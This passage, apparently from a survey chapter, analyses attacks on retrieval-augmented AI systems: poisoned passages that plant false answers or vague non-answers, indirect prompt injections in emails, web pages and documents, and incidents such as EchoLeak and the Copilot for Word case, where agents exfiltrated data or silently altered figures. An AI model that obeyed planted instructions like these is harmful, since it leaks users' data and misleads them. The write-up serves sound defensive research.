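So a passage that nearly always works alone works about half the time among four genuine ones. With several planted passages, the product formula becomes a sum over how many the retriever returns:

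$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(j\text{ planted passages in the top-}k)\times s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the success rate with $j$ planted passages, as in the table. For example, if the top 5 contained all five planted passages for 80 of the 100 Natural Questions targets and four for the other 20, planted passages would make up 96% of the top 5 on average, which matches the measured share. The formula then gives $0.8\times 100\% + 0.2\times 90\% = 98\%$, close to the measured 97%. PoisonedRAG's headline result therefore depends on planted passages nearly filling the context.

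Even so, 48% is high for one passage against four. A likely reason is that few of the four contain the correct answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had GPT-4o-mini judge the relevance of the top five passages retrieved for 50 questions from Natural Questions, without any attack. For most questions, it judged fewer than three of the five relevant.

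Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the attack on newer models. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, the target answer appeared in 60 of 100 answers from Llama-3-8B, and with five it appeared in 96. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B was about as vulnerable, at 57 and 95. In each of the 96 cases where five passages succeeded against the smaller model, at least one of them still produced the target answer after the other four were removed.

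They also looked for planted passages that fail alone but succeed when combined with a genuine one, which would mean that a planted passage need not work alone to change the answer. Of 311 candidates built for this purpose, only 7 fit this pattern with Llama-3-8B and none did with Llama-3.1-70B.

**Discrediting the correct answer.** Zhang, Chen and colleagues limited the attacker to one passage per question. The retriever still returned PoisonedRAG's passage for 99% of Natural Questions targets, but the attack's success rate fell to between 52% and 69% across four GPT models. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, keeps the question as the trigger but changes the payload to state that the correct answer is outdated and that recent data support the target answer. In a second version, a language model rewrites this payload as a fluent statement. The two versions succeeded for 85% to 97% of the same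 questions. Their retrieval rate was 98%, so the whole gain came from the passage's effect on the answer after retrieval.

A CorruptRAG payload includes a claim that the genuine passages contradicting it are outdated. This may be why its success rate stayed about the same when the system retrieved 30 passages instead of 5. A defence that supplies extra correct knowledge also reduced CorruptRAG's success rate only from 97% to 80%, compared with a drop from 69% to 14% for PoisonedRAG with a single passage.

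The attacker has to know the correct answer in advance. This is easy for a public fact, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can usually ask the system itself. It would be harder for a question about a company's internal files if the attacker could submit documents but not query the system.

*ToxicRAG* also presents its single planted document as an update to existing knowledge. Other attacks give the model false reasoning to follow. *AdversarialCoT* (2026) describes a search that refines a chain of misleading reasoning steps inside one document, and reports success rates up to 23% higher than earlier attacks.

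Genuine passages offer some protection. *MIRAGE* tested one planted document on biomedical questions against one to five documents that gave the correct answer in different words. The attack succeeded less often with each correct document added, but it still worked against five. In one example about a news event, the model preferred the planted text because it was more detailed, and dismissed a real Reuters report as an early and conflicting account.

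Some of the evidence on recent models comes from genuine text that has gone out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official information had changed, such as medical advice that authorities later withdrew. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without help. After reading one document containing the old advice, it got 74 of those 83 wrong. The model saw no current document contradicting the old one, so the result doesn't show how much the old document would sway it if competing documents were also present.

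Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models detect that a document has expired. They gave four open models the same old document and dated the question either before or after the advice changed. The dates alone made little difference. When the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. A model that depends on explicit statements about what is outdated may be easy to mislead with a false one, which would help explain CorruptRAG's success.

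### Refusals and vague answers

Some attackers may only want the system to stop being useful. A competitor of the router company, for instance, would gain if the company's help desk could no longer answer questions about lost connections. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov showed that a single planted document can make a RAG system refuse to answer, an attack known as jamming. The generation condition still applies, but the attacker wants a refusal instead of a false statement.

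Refusals are easy to notice, so an operator may look for the cause. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) aimed for a less noticeable "soft failure", in which the system fluently discusses the subject but doesn't answer the question. Asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", for example, it might talk about the song at length and cite invented disagreements between sources. A user would probably assume that the corpus lacked the information.

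The DEJA attack plants one document per question. The document consists of the question, a linking text that also helps with retrieval, and a payload that casts doubt on the available answers. A language model grades each resulting answer on whether it resolves the question, how specific its facts are and how much real information it contains. The search keeps the payloads whose answers score closest to a chosen low level, with an extra penalty for answers that are too informative, and has a language model revise and combine them. It repeats this until an answer is close enough to that level or the search reaches its limit.

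The tests used only questions that the system answered properly before the attack. Across three datasets and three models from 2023 (Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama-2), 80% to 98% of the answers became soft failures and fewer than 15% became refusals. Jamming, prompt injection and PoisonedRAG produced fewer soft failures, but Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues had adapted these attacks from other goals.

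Retrieving more passages did not weaken the attack. On Natural Questions, as the number rose from 4 to 10, the soft-failure rate stayed above 93% for both Llama-2 models and rose from 86% to 92% for Mistral-7B. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the models' attention favours the payload. It may also be easier to make a model hedge than state a false answer, because the planted passage only has to appear to conflict with the genuine ones, not outweigh them. Extra genuine passages would not remove that conflict.

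### What the success rates miss

Most of these studies need a quick way to decide whether an attack worked. Zou and colleagues used substring matching, which counts a success whenever the target answer appears anywhere in the model's reply. They also read the Natural Questions replies, and the two methods mostly agreed. For GPT-4, the attack success rate was 97% by substring matching and 92% by human reading. One reply that only substring matching counted as a success said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber.

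That check used five planted passages per question, so the models rarely received two conflicting accounts. Substring matching is probably least reliable with one planted passage, because the model may mention both answers. Dahal and Xiong found the target answer in 60 of 100 HotpotQA replies, but a judge model classed only 35 as endorsing it and gave no clear verdict on another 9 of the 100. For Natural Questions, the count fell from 64 to 42 when the judge was used. With a clean corpus, 17 of the 100 HotpotQA replies still contained the target answer, perhaps partly because some HotpotQA answers are "yes" or "no".

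The judge was also imperfect. In a check of 95 replies, it gave a clear verdict on 69, and human readers agreed with 64 of those verdicts. Published success rates for single planted passages may therefore overstate how often a model asserts the false answer.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still uses substring matching to measure both attack success and accuracy. In one of its tests on Natural Questions, GPT-5 scored 13% on attack success and 99% on accuracy. These add up to 112%, so at least 12% of its replies must have contained both the target answer and the correct one, and one cannot tell from the scores which of the two GPT-5 presented as correct. The test also had a defence switched on, so it does not measure how vulnerable GPT-5 is without one.

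The choice of questions also matters. Zou and colleagues used closed questions, such as who runs a company, because short factual answers are easy to score. But some of the motives they describe, such as steering shoppers towards a brand, involve open questions. A customer who asks what to do about bad wifi needs several pieces of advice, and a planted ticket could add a fraudulent phone number to an otherwise correct reply. Tests on closed questions do not measure how often a model would include that number.

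GPT-4 also picked the target answers at random, with the only requirement that they be wrong. One target answer was that diamond, not quartz, is the most stable mineral at the Earth's surface. A real attacker could choose a more believable lie, which the model might be less likely to reject based on its own knowledge.

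## Why models follow instructions in retrieved text

Most of the payloads described so far were false statements, which have to compete with the genuine passages around them. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead plants an instruction telling the model what to answer or do.

### What counts as an injection

Simon Willison, an independent researcher, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, according to VentureBeat. Early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) instead described attackers who place prompts in data that a model is likely to retrieve while working for someone else. For example, an assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser could follow instructions hidden on the web page the reader had open.

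Indirect injection differs from similar attacks in who writes the text, who is harmed, and whether the text gives the model information or instructions.

| Attack | Who writes the text | Who is harmed | What the text does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | Usually the operator | Commands |
| Jailbreak | The user | Often third parties | Commands or persuades |
| Knowledge corruption | A third party | Usually the user | Informs, falsely |
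| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | The user or the operator | Commands |

Direct injection, which overrides the operator's instructions, overlaps with jailbreaking, which seeks help that the developer has trained the model to refuse. On the router company's help desk, a ticket that gives a fraudulent number as the support line is knowledge corruption, while a ticket that tells the model to add the number to every reply is an indirect injection.

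Researchers often classify injections by route instead of author. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls an injection direct if it arrives in the user's input and indirect if it arrives in outside content. Classifying by author usually gives the same result, but Greshake and colleagues describe an exception in which a reader copies text from a web page that adds a hidden prompt to it, then pastes it into ChatGPT. This injection is direct by route, even though the reader is the victim. Authorship is therefore a better guide to who the victim is, while the route shows which part of the system the text passes through.

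### Hard cases

The command "restart the server" in a manual is addressed to a human reader, and a model that repeats it to an employee who asked how to fix a fault is working correctly. An attacker can also phrase a command to the model as a fact, such as a claim that the company's assistant always recommends a certain product. In the table, "commands" therefore means that the text directs the model's own behaviour, whatever its wording.

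A model can make the same mistake without an attacker. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, set up a model as an email client and told it to summarise messages and never act on requests inside them. One harmless message about a team event asked for a confirmation, and the model sent one. An attacker could exploit the same failure.

**A user who asks the model to follow a document.** Suppose a customer asks an assistant to set up a router according to a guide in the corpus. The assistant should follow the guide's steps because the customer has given it some authority, but that authority has limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes indirect attacks as malicious instructions in third-party content that try to redirect an agent (a model that can take actions, such as sending email or running programs) beyond the user's request.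 A planted step that sends the customer's password to a stranger clearly falls outside the request. A step that installs an extra program is harder to judge, and no general rule about documents will settle it.

A passage that says it is the only reliable source makes a claim about the other passages but doesn't order a particular answer. CorruptRAG's payloads also made a claim about other passages when they called the correct answer outdated. If the model treats the claim as evidence and gets the answer wrong, the attack is knowledge corruption, and the passage is false about the sources as well as the subject. Attackers can combine such a claim with an order, as in the payload that Chang and colleagues used in most of their tests, which claimed to be the only trusted text and also ordered a fixed answer. Removing the order would leave the false claim in place.

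**An attack that also alters the user's query.** *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can add text to the end of every query, for instance through a compromised browser plugin or a server that relays requests. The added text contains a question and an instruction to answer it. The attacker also plants passages that begin with that question and support a false answer. Whatever the user asks, the altered query retrieves the planted passages, and the model answers the attacker's question instead. In the paper's example, it would name Michael Bay as the director of *Inception*.

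PIDP-Attack produced the false answer 98.1% of the time on average, compared with 45.8% when the query was altered but no passages were planted. PoisonedRAG reached 92%, but the comparison is uneven because PoisonedRAG requires knowing the user's question in advance, while PIDP-Attack requires altering it.

PIDP-Attack combines two attacks. Its passages contain claims but no commands, which makes them a form of knowledge corruption, and it separately inserts a command into the user's message. A model that obeyed its user and ignored every command in retrieved passages would therefore still obey the inserted one. An attacker who controls a relay server might also be able to rewrite the model's replies, and would then need neither the passages nor the command.

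### One sequence of tokens

The model receives the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the retrieved passages and the user's question as one sequence of tokens. Software inserts special tokens to mark the role of each part, such as one that opens the user's turn. In a simple RAG system, the passages and the question may share one turn, with only ordinary text between them. In an agent, search results usually arrive in a separate turn for tool output.

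The model processes these markers like any other token, turning them into vectors that it can use when processing later tokens. This computation does not prevent a passage from acting as an instruction. A marker affects the model's behaviour only because the model learned to respond to it in training.

Older computer systems can separate instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues point out that processors can mark regions of memory as not executable, so that data stored there cannot run as a program. Language models have no equivalent, and their training makes the problem worse. A model trained only to continue text might answer "What is 1+1?" with another question, so developers train it further on requests paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. The model then tends to carry out requests, and an imperative in a retrieved passage looks much like one from a user.

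To limit this, developers train models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the operator above the user and the user above tool output. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), such training improved resistance even to kinds of injection absent from the training data. But attackers can exploit the hierarchy by making planted text look as though it came from a more privileged source, as *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes. A model that mistakes the source ranks the text too high, even though it applies the hierarchy correctly.

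The surrounding software can cause the same problem even when the model makes no error. *When Context Gets Root* describes attacks in which the software rebuilds outside content at a higher level of the instruction hierarchy before the model receives it.

### Measuring the separation

Zverev and colleagues proposed a measure of how well a model separates instructions from data. They treat a model $g$ as having one input for instructions and another for data. Take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a probe $x$, which is a short request unrelated to the task. The separation score is

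$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)\right]$$

Here $+$ joins two texts, $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much two distributions of outputs differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. The score is zero if the model behaves the same way wherever the probe appears.

Nobody can compare all possible outputs, so in practice Zverev and colleagues use probes with a telltale answer. In one test, the task is to judge the sentiment of a sentence about a poorly received product, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the reply, the model has answered the probe. The practical score is

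$$\widehat{\mathrm{sep}} = \frac{\text{probes answered as instructions but not as data}}{\text{probes answered as instructions}}$$

For example, if a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are in the instructions, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data, its score is 20/80, or 25%. Its utility is the share of probes it answers when they are in the instructions, here 80%, and is a rough check that it can do what it is asked.

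They ran 9,160 such tests on nine models from 2023 and 2024. Scores ranged from 13.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3 to 73.2% for Google's smallest Gemma model. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, below the older GPT-3.5's 56.6%, perhaps because a stronger model can do both tasks in one reply.

These scores overstate the problem somewhat. Zverev and colleagues put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message, although developers train models to answer users. When they told GPT-4 explicitly which part was data, its score rose to 95.3%. GPT-4 helped write the test set, which may have given it an advantage. The same kind of prompt did not raise the larger Gemma model's score.

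Further training raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. Llama-2's utility dropped from 83.3% to 16.5%, so it had largely stopped answering the probes even when they were given as instructions.

The measure also can't distinguish a model that treated the probe as data from one that overlooked it. The probes are harmless questions that don't conflict with the user's task, so a low score shows that a model will take on an additional request, but it is weaker evidence that the model would abandon the user's request.

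### Inside the model

A model might follow a planted instruction because its internal representation of the passage resembles that of a user's message. Or it might represent the source correctly and follow the instruction anyway. Outputs alone can't show which explanation is correct.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used role probes, simple classifiers that estimate each token's role from a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on ordinary web text, placing each piece unchanged in five roles: system, user, tool output, the model's reasoning and its reply. Only the role markers differed, so the probes could learn only how the markers affect the activations.

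They then ran the probes on four open models, using user messages from 200 real conversations. When the messages were moved into the tool-output turn, the probes still gave the user role a probability of 76% to 88%, and the tool role no more than 20%. How the text read affected the probes' results more than the marker around it did.

Ye and colleagues tested whether this matters for attacks by hiding a command to upload a file of secrets in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They put the same command in 212 framings, some of which explicitly attributed the text to the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probes scored the command's tokens as least like a user's message, and 70% of the time in the group scored as most like one. The relationship held after Ye and colleagues controlled for the role that each framing claimed, though the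 framings may also have affected success in other ways.

They also tested text written in the style of a model's own reasoning. Models complied 61% of the time when this text was added to harmful requests. The rate fell to 10% when another model rewrote the text to keep the argument but remove the style. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the content seems to have mattered little.

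Ye and colleagues conclude that models which resist injections do so by recognising familiar attacks, without reliably tracking where text came from. This would explain why models with good benchmark scores fail against attackers who keep trying new wording. They probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the conclusion may not hold for larger commercial models.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) also found weaker signals when it used the probes to detect injections on newer Qwen and Gemma models. It reports two scores for each model, 0.82 and 0.63 for Qwen and 0.80 and 0.76 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measured how far planted text resembled a system prompt instead of a user's message, so it is not a direct repeat of the original test.

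Another line of research examines attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when computing later ones. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a study in which certain attention heads shifted from the original instruction to the injected text. *IterInject* (2026) tested whether such attention causes the failure, using 28 successful injections against Qwen3.5-27B. Blocking attention to the injected text in layers 31 to 47 reversed nine of them (32%), compared with four for early layers and three for late layers. The middle layers therefore appear to contribute, but the comparison is rough because the sample is small, and two-thirds of the injections still succeeded with those layers blocked.

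### How often retrieved instructions work

In Chang and colleagues' retrieval tests, each planted text carried an instruction to answer "Yes". They extended these tests by having 11 open models write the answers. The models came from the Qwen3, Llama-3 and Vicuna families and had up to 32 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful only if the system answered "Yes" with the planted text but not without it.

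The success rate was close to 100% for most combinations of model and corpus. The rate depends partly on whether the retriever returns the planted text, which explains much of the lower success on MS MARCO, where it did so least often. Instruction-tuned models were generally more vulnerable than versions without that training, as would be expected if the training rewards following instructions. Larger models were no less vulnerable. The Qwen models behaved almost identically at every size, and the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna was in some cases more vulnerable than the 7-billion-parameter one.

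A single instruction therefore seems more effective than a single false statement. In their other test, one false passage changed Llama-2-7B's answers for at most 58% of questions. The two tests used different models and questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Leading laboratories report much lower rates for their own models, but on a different kind of test. Two system cards from September 2026 use a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with model developers and the British and American government AI institutes. It covers coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Instructions hidden in outside content are meant to make an agent do serious harm, such as stealing or destroying data or moving money. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions and kept those that worked across several models.

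Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports 1,810 attacks from the same competition rounds. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds in a scenario within a given number of attempts.

| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
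| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | Not given | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not given | Not given | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | Not given | 27.0% |

Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection-specific protections but with their general safety classifiers on. These classifiers passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This made little difference to the result: one attack succeeded in 1,653 runs on the older model, and four succeeded in 5,471 runs on Fable 5.1 itself. The other companies' models may have had extra safeguards.

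Over 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 4.1% of scenarios that involved operating a computer through its screen, 0.3% of coding scenarios and none of the scenarios that used other tools.

OpenAI also runs an internal test with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. GPT-6 Astra failed on 0.21% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, down from 3.77% for the earlier model. OpenAI uses GPT-Red in training too, so the test may partly reward familiarity with that attacker. Direct attacks, where a user tries to override the operator, were already easier to resist and now succeed 0.01% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of them. It also notes that these percentages do not give the probability of a breach in a working product.

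These results don't show how the same models would do on Chang and colleagues' test. An order to steal a password is suspicious in itself, so a model can refuse it without identifying who wrote it. An order to answer "Yes", or to recommend one brand of router, gives the model much less reason to refuse. OpenAI has dropped an older injection test that covered search and function-calling because recent models scored nearly perfectly on it.

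Gray Swan's attacks are fixed in advance, which is another limit. Anthropic warns that a model can resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, and it runs separate tests with attackers who revise their text after each attempt.

### Can the separation ever be perfect?

Some of this evidence suggests that no model can separate instructions from data perfectly. A model processes both kinds of text through the same computation, and it has to interpret a passage to use it. Whether a sentence is an instruction to the model also depends on context, as with the setup guide.

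The claim that no model can perfectly separate instructions from data can only apply to useful models, because a model that ignored its data input altogether would separate them perfectly but be useless for RAG. Zverev and colleagues found that, across their models and methods, higher separation scores tended to come with lower utility. GPT-4 was an exception, because telling it which part of its input was data raised its separation score and also raised its utility from 83.3% to 96.6%. They acknowledge that experiments can't prove separation impossible, and expect that a solution will need new approaches, perhaps in the design of the models.

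A second reply is that training has made models more resistant. The failure rate of OpenAI's models on indirect attacks fell about eighteenfold from one model to the next, so the earlier model had not reached any theoretical limit. Ye and colleagues would answer that the newer model has learned to recognise more attacks. We can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right, because under either one the model would score well on attacks resembling those in training.

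Low attack success rates can also matter a lot when one planted text reaches many people. Anthropic gives the example of the same email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each of a thousand agents independently had a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one would obey would be $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. In practice the chances are probably not independent, because copies of one model tend to react alike to the same text. An attacker who found a text that worked could expect it to work repeatedly.

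Another objection is that even perfectly separating instructions from data would not be enough. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people, more than orders to ignore previous instructions. An attacker's support ticket might claim that the company has changed its refund procedure and give a new account number. A model could treat that ticket purely as data, follow only its operator's instruction to process refunds correctly, and still send the money to the attacker.

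## Complete attacks on working systems

A model that obeys a planted instruction to recommend one brand of router does limited harm. A model that obeys an instruction to send out a password can do a great deal. For a working system, the product formula for a single planted passage therefore needs a third factor:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{obeyed}\mid\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{consequence}\mid\text{obeyed})$$

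"Obeyed" covers both repeating a planted claim and carrying out a planted instruction. The last factor depends mostly on what the surrounding software lets the model read and do. Few studies measure all three factors.

### Ten reused passages among seven novels

Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked OpenWebUI, a popular chat program that answers questions from files its user uploads. They kept its default settings, so MiniLM retrieved the passages and the language model received the top three. The corpus was the seven Harry Potter books, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers.

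The researchers reused ten passages that they had optimised for Harry Potter queries in MS MARCO, each containing a hostile description of the character, and inserted them at random points in the first Harry Potter book. OpenWebUI then split the book into chunks by its own rules, so planted text often shared a chunk with the story around it. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions about how the books present Harry Potter and judged whether each answer was negative about him. The researchers checked those judgements by hand.

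| Text added to the books | Planted text in the top 3 | Answers negative about Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 0% |
| The hostile description alone | 5% | 0% |
| Ten GASLITE passages | 65% | 35% |

These percentages correspond to 13 and 7 of the 20 questions. If planted text affected answers only when the retriever returned it, 7 of the 13 answers that could have turned negative did, about 54%. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 81%.

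The retrieval rate was high for MiniLM. In the MS MARCO tests on that model, ten passages reached the top 10 for only 37.9% of unseen queries. Novels rarely contain direct answers to questions about their characters, so the planted passages probably only had to outrank weak matches. The attack did little harm because the program could only write a reply and the payload was an opinion about a fictional wizard.

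### One planted email and an agent that can run code

Chang and colleagues tested far more powerful agents, which could search a mailbox, send email, read the contact list and run Python programs. The corpus was the mailbox of one employee of Enron, the energy company whose internal emails became public after its collapse. A Claude model wrote ten questions that this employee might often ask, such as how the company checks deals and confirms them with brokers. For each question, the researchers planted one email with a ten-token trigger.

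The agent often reworded the question before searching, which could have made a trigger built for the original wording ineffective. The planted email still reached the top five results in at least 98% of runs, so the attack's success depended almost entirely on whether the agent followed the email's instructions. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the attack, one with the trigger alone and one with the user's question added after it.

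| What the planted email asked for | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed answer | 2–16% | 0–4% |
| A phishing link sent to every contact | 92–98% | 58–84% |
| A script that steals private keys, run by a single agent | 2–4% | 22–26% |
| A script that steals private keys, run by a team of agents | 72–80% | 36–42% |

The keys were SSH keys, files that let their holder log in to other computers. GPT-4o almost never ran the script when it worked alone, yet it sent the phishing link to nearly everyone. Chang and colleagues suggest that it avoided acting on text that looked overtly harmful but completed routine email tasks.

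In the team, a coordinating agent assigns tasks to others that search the mailbox, write code or run it. Chang and colleagues think the attack succeeded there because each agent sees only part of the job. The agent that runs the script gets it from another agent, without the planted email or the user's question, so nothing about the script seems out of place.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers also adapted the payload for the team, using a template from an earlier study, so the jump from 2–4% to 72–80% reflects two changes at once. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose much less, which they attribute to the model following instructions inconsistently.

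One comparison suggests that the trigger makes the model more likely to follow the payload, as well as helping the payload get retrieved. When the researchers placed the payload directly in the team's context without a trigger, GPT-4o ran the script in 58% of runs. When the trigger and the user's question came before the payload, it ran the script in 80%. An email that appears to be about the user's question may look more like part of the task. But the 58% figure had a standard deviation of 18 points across repeated runs, so the difference could partly be chance.

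GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and newer models resist injection much better. The system used embedding search alone, without keyword search or a reranker (a second model that rescores the retrieved passages). The attacker also knew each question in advance.

### Hidden text on social web pages

A web page can contain text that is hidden from readers but that a program extracting text for a corpus may still pick up. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) bases its benchmark, OpenRAG-Soc, on this technique. The benchmark has 6,200 pages that resemble social media posts, with payloads in five carriers: hidden text, text positioned off the screen, image descriptions, labels for screen readers, and zero-width characters, which take up no space when displayed. Roughly half of the pages are visible variants, and every page has a counterpart without a payload for comparison.

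Guo and Wei ran the pages through both keyword and embedding retrievers, normally passing five passages to the model. They used four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the prompt, they told the model not to follow any instructions in the retrieved text. They then tested three defences: removing hidden markup, cleaning up unusual characters, and making the model cite a passage for every sentence.

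| Carrier | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, all three defences |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 34.0% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 4.8% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 4.2% |
| Screen-reader labels | 9.6% | 5.1% |
| Average | 24.9% | 4.7% |

About a quarter of the attacks thus still worked despite a written warning in the prompt. Results on 2,350 real blogs, documentation pages and forum posts were similar. Without defences, 22.7% of the attacks succeeded, or 28.9% when Guo and Wei used adaptive payloads. With all three defences, the rates were 4.3% and 5.4%.

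Nearly half of the failures that remained after the defences were applied came from instructions in ordinary visible text, which cleaning up hidden markup does not remove.

An automatic detector decided whether a model had obeyed the injected instructions. In a sample that people also labelled, it wrongly flagged 43 of 840 replies that had not obeyed, or 5%, about the same as the attack success rate with all defences on. When people relabelled part of the results, the averages moved by no more than 0.8 points, so most of the remaining successful attacks are probably real. The success rate combines retrieval and obedience, which Guo and Wei do not report separately. The models had no tools, so the benchmark does not measure the consequences of a successful attack.

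### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches its user's emails and files to answer questions. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, privately told Microsoft that an outsider could use it to steal a company's data by sending one email. The flaw became known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack step by step.

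The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email to an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, its search can bring that email into the context along with internal documents. Reports call the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything, though they do have to use Copilot.

Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions in incoming content missed the email because the text read like a normal business request to a human colleague. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so the answer gave the employee no hint of where the request came from.

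**Consequence.** Copilot could not send email by itself. The planted text instead led it to put sensitive details from its context into a web address in its answer, and three further protections failed:

- A filter removed links to outside sites, but it recognised only one of the ways to write them.
- The address was that of an image, and the chat window loaded images automatically, so the employee did not need to click.
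- A browser policy blocked images from unapproved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The attacker's server received the data through that service.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. Aim Labs published the details on June 11. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included stripping such links and images from incoming content. They also mention reports of a new option to exclude outside communications from Copilot's context in some settings.

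Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, but it was a demonstration by researchers. They give no success rates, so it is unclear how often the system would have retrieved the email or followed its instructions.

### Later attacks on commercial assistants

Researchers have since found similar chains in other products. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* describes an attack that Noma Security disclosed in December 2025. An attacker could plant text in a shared document, calendar invitation or email, and an employee's ordinary search, such as a request to see the company's budgets, was enough to retrieve it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate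 Data* reports that Google changed how its products interact with their retrieval and indexing systems, and separated two products that had shared a language model.

In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed an attack on Google's Gemini assistant. According to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026), the attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The attacker did not need to optimise the text for retrieval, because the event's date was enough for Gemini to retrieve it. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini read the day's events and followed the instructions. It wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new event, which the attacker could see under many companies' settings, and gave the user a harmless answer. Google has fixed the flaw.

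The clearest case of a search system choosing a planted file by itself involves Copilot for Word. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) reports a test by the researcher Håkon Måløy in which Copilot searched his online storage for material for a quarterly report. It selected a planted market analysis, even though it was outside the folder that held the other sources. The file contained hidden instructions in white text on a white background. Word removes colour and font size before it passes text to the model, so the model could read the instructions like any other text.

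Copilot halved every financial figure in the new report and copied the instructions into it, again in white text, without mentioning either change. When Måløy used that report as the only source for the next quarter's, the same thing happened. The planted file was no longer involved, so someone investigating the wrong figures would find only a document the company had produced.

Microsoft first blocked the original wording and later moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy said that modified instructions worked the next day on GPT-5.6. He also said that this type of attack still worked when he published on July 28. He reported no use by real attackers.

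In December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. They used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. In all three, a planted email led Copilot to collect confidential information, and Microsoft's protections against injection failed to stop it. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains, the attacks differed in how the data left:

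- Copilot put the data in an image address, which Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched.
- Copilot created a document containing such an address, and Microsoft's background software opened it.
- Copilot ran Python code that got around the network restrictions on the place where it runs.

Microsoft had patched all three by November 15. Cato knew of no affected customers.

### Three conditions for data theft

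Willison (2025), commenting on EchoLeak, argued that any system is open to this kind of theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send information out. He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta".

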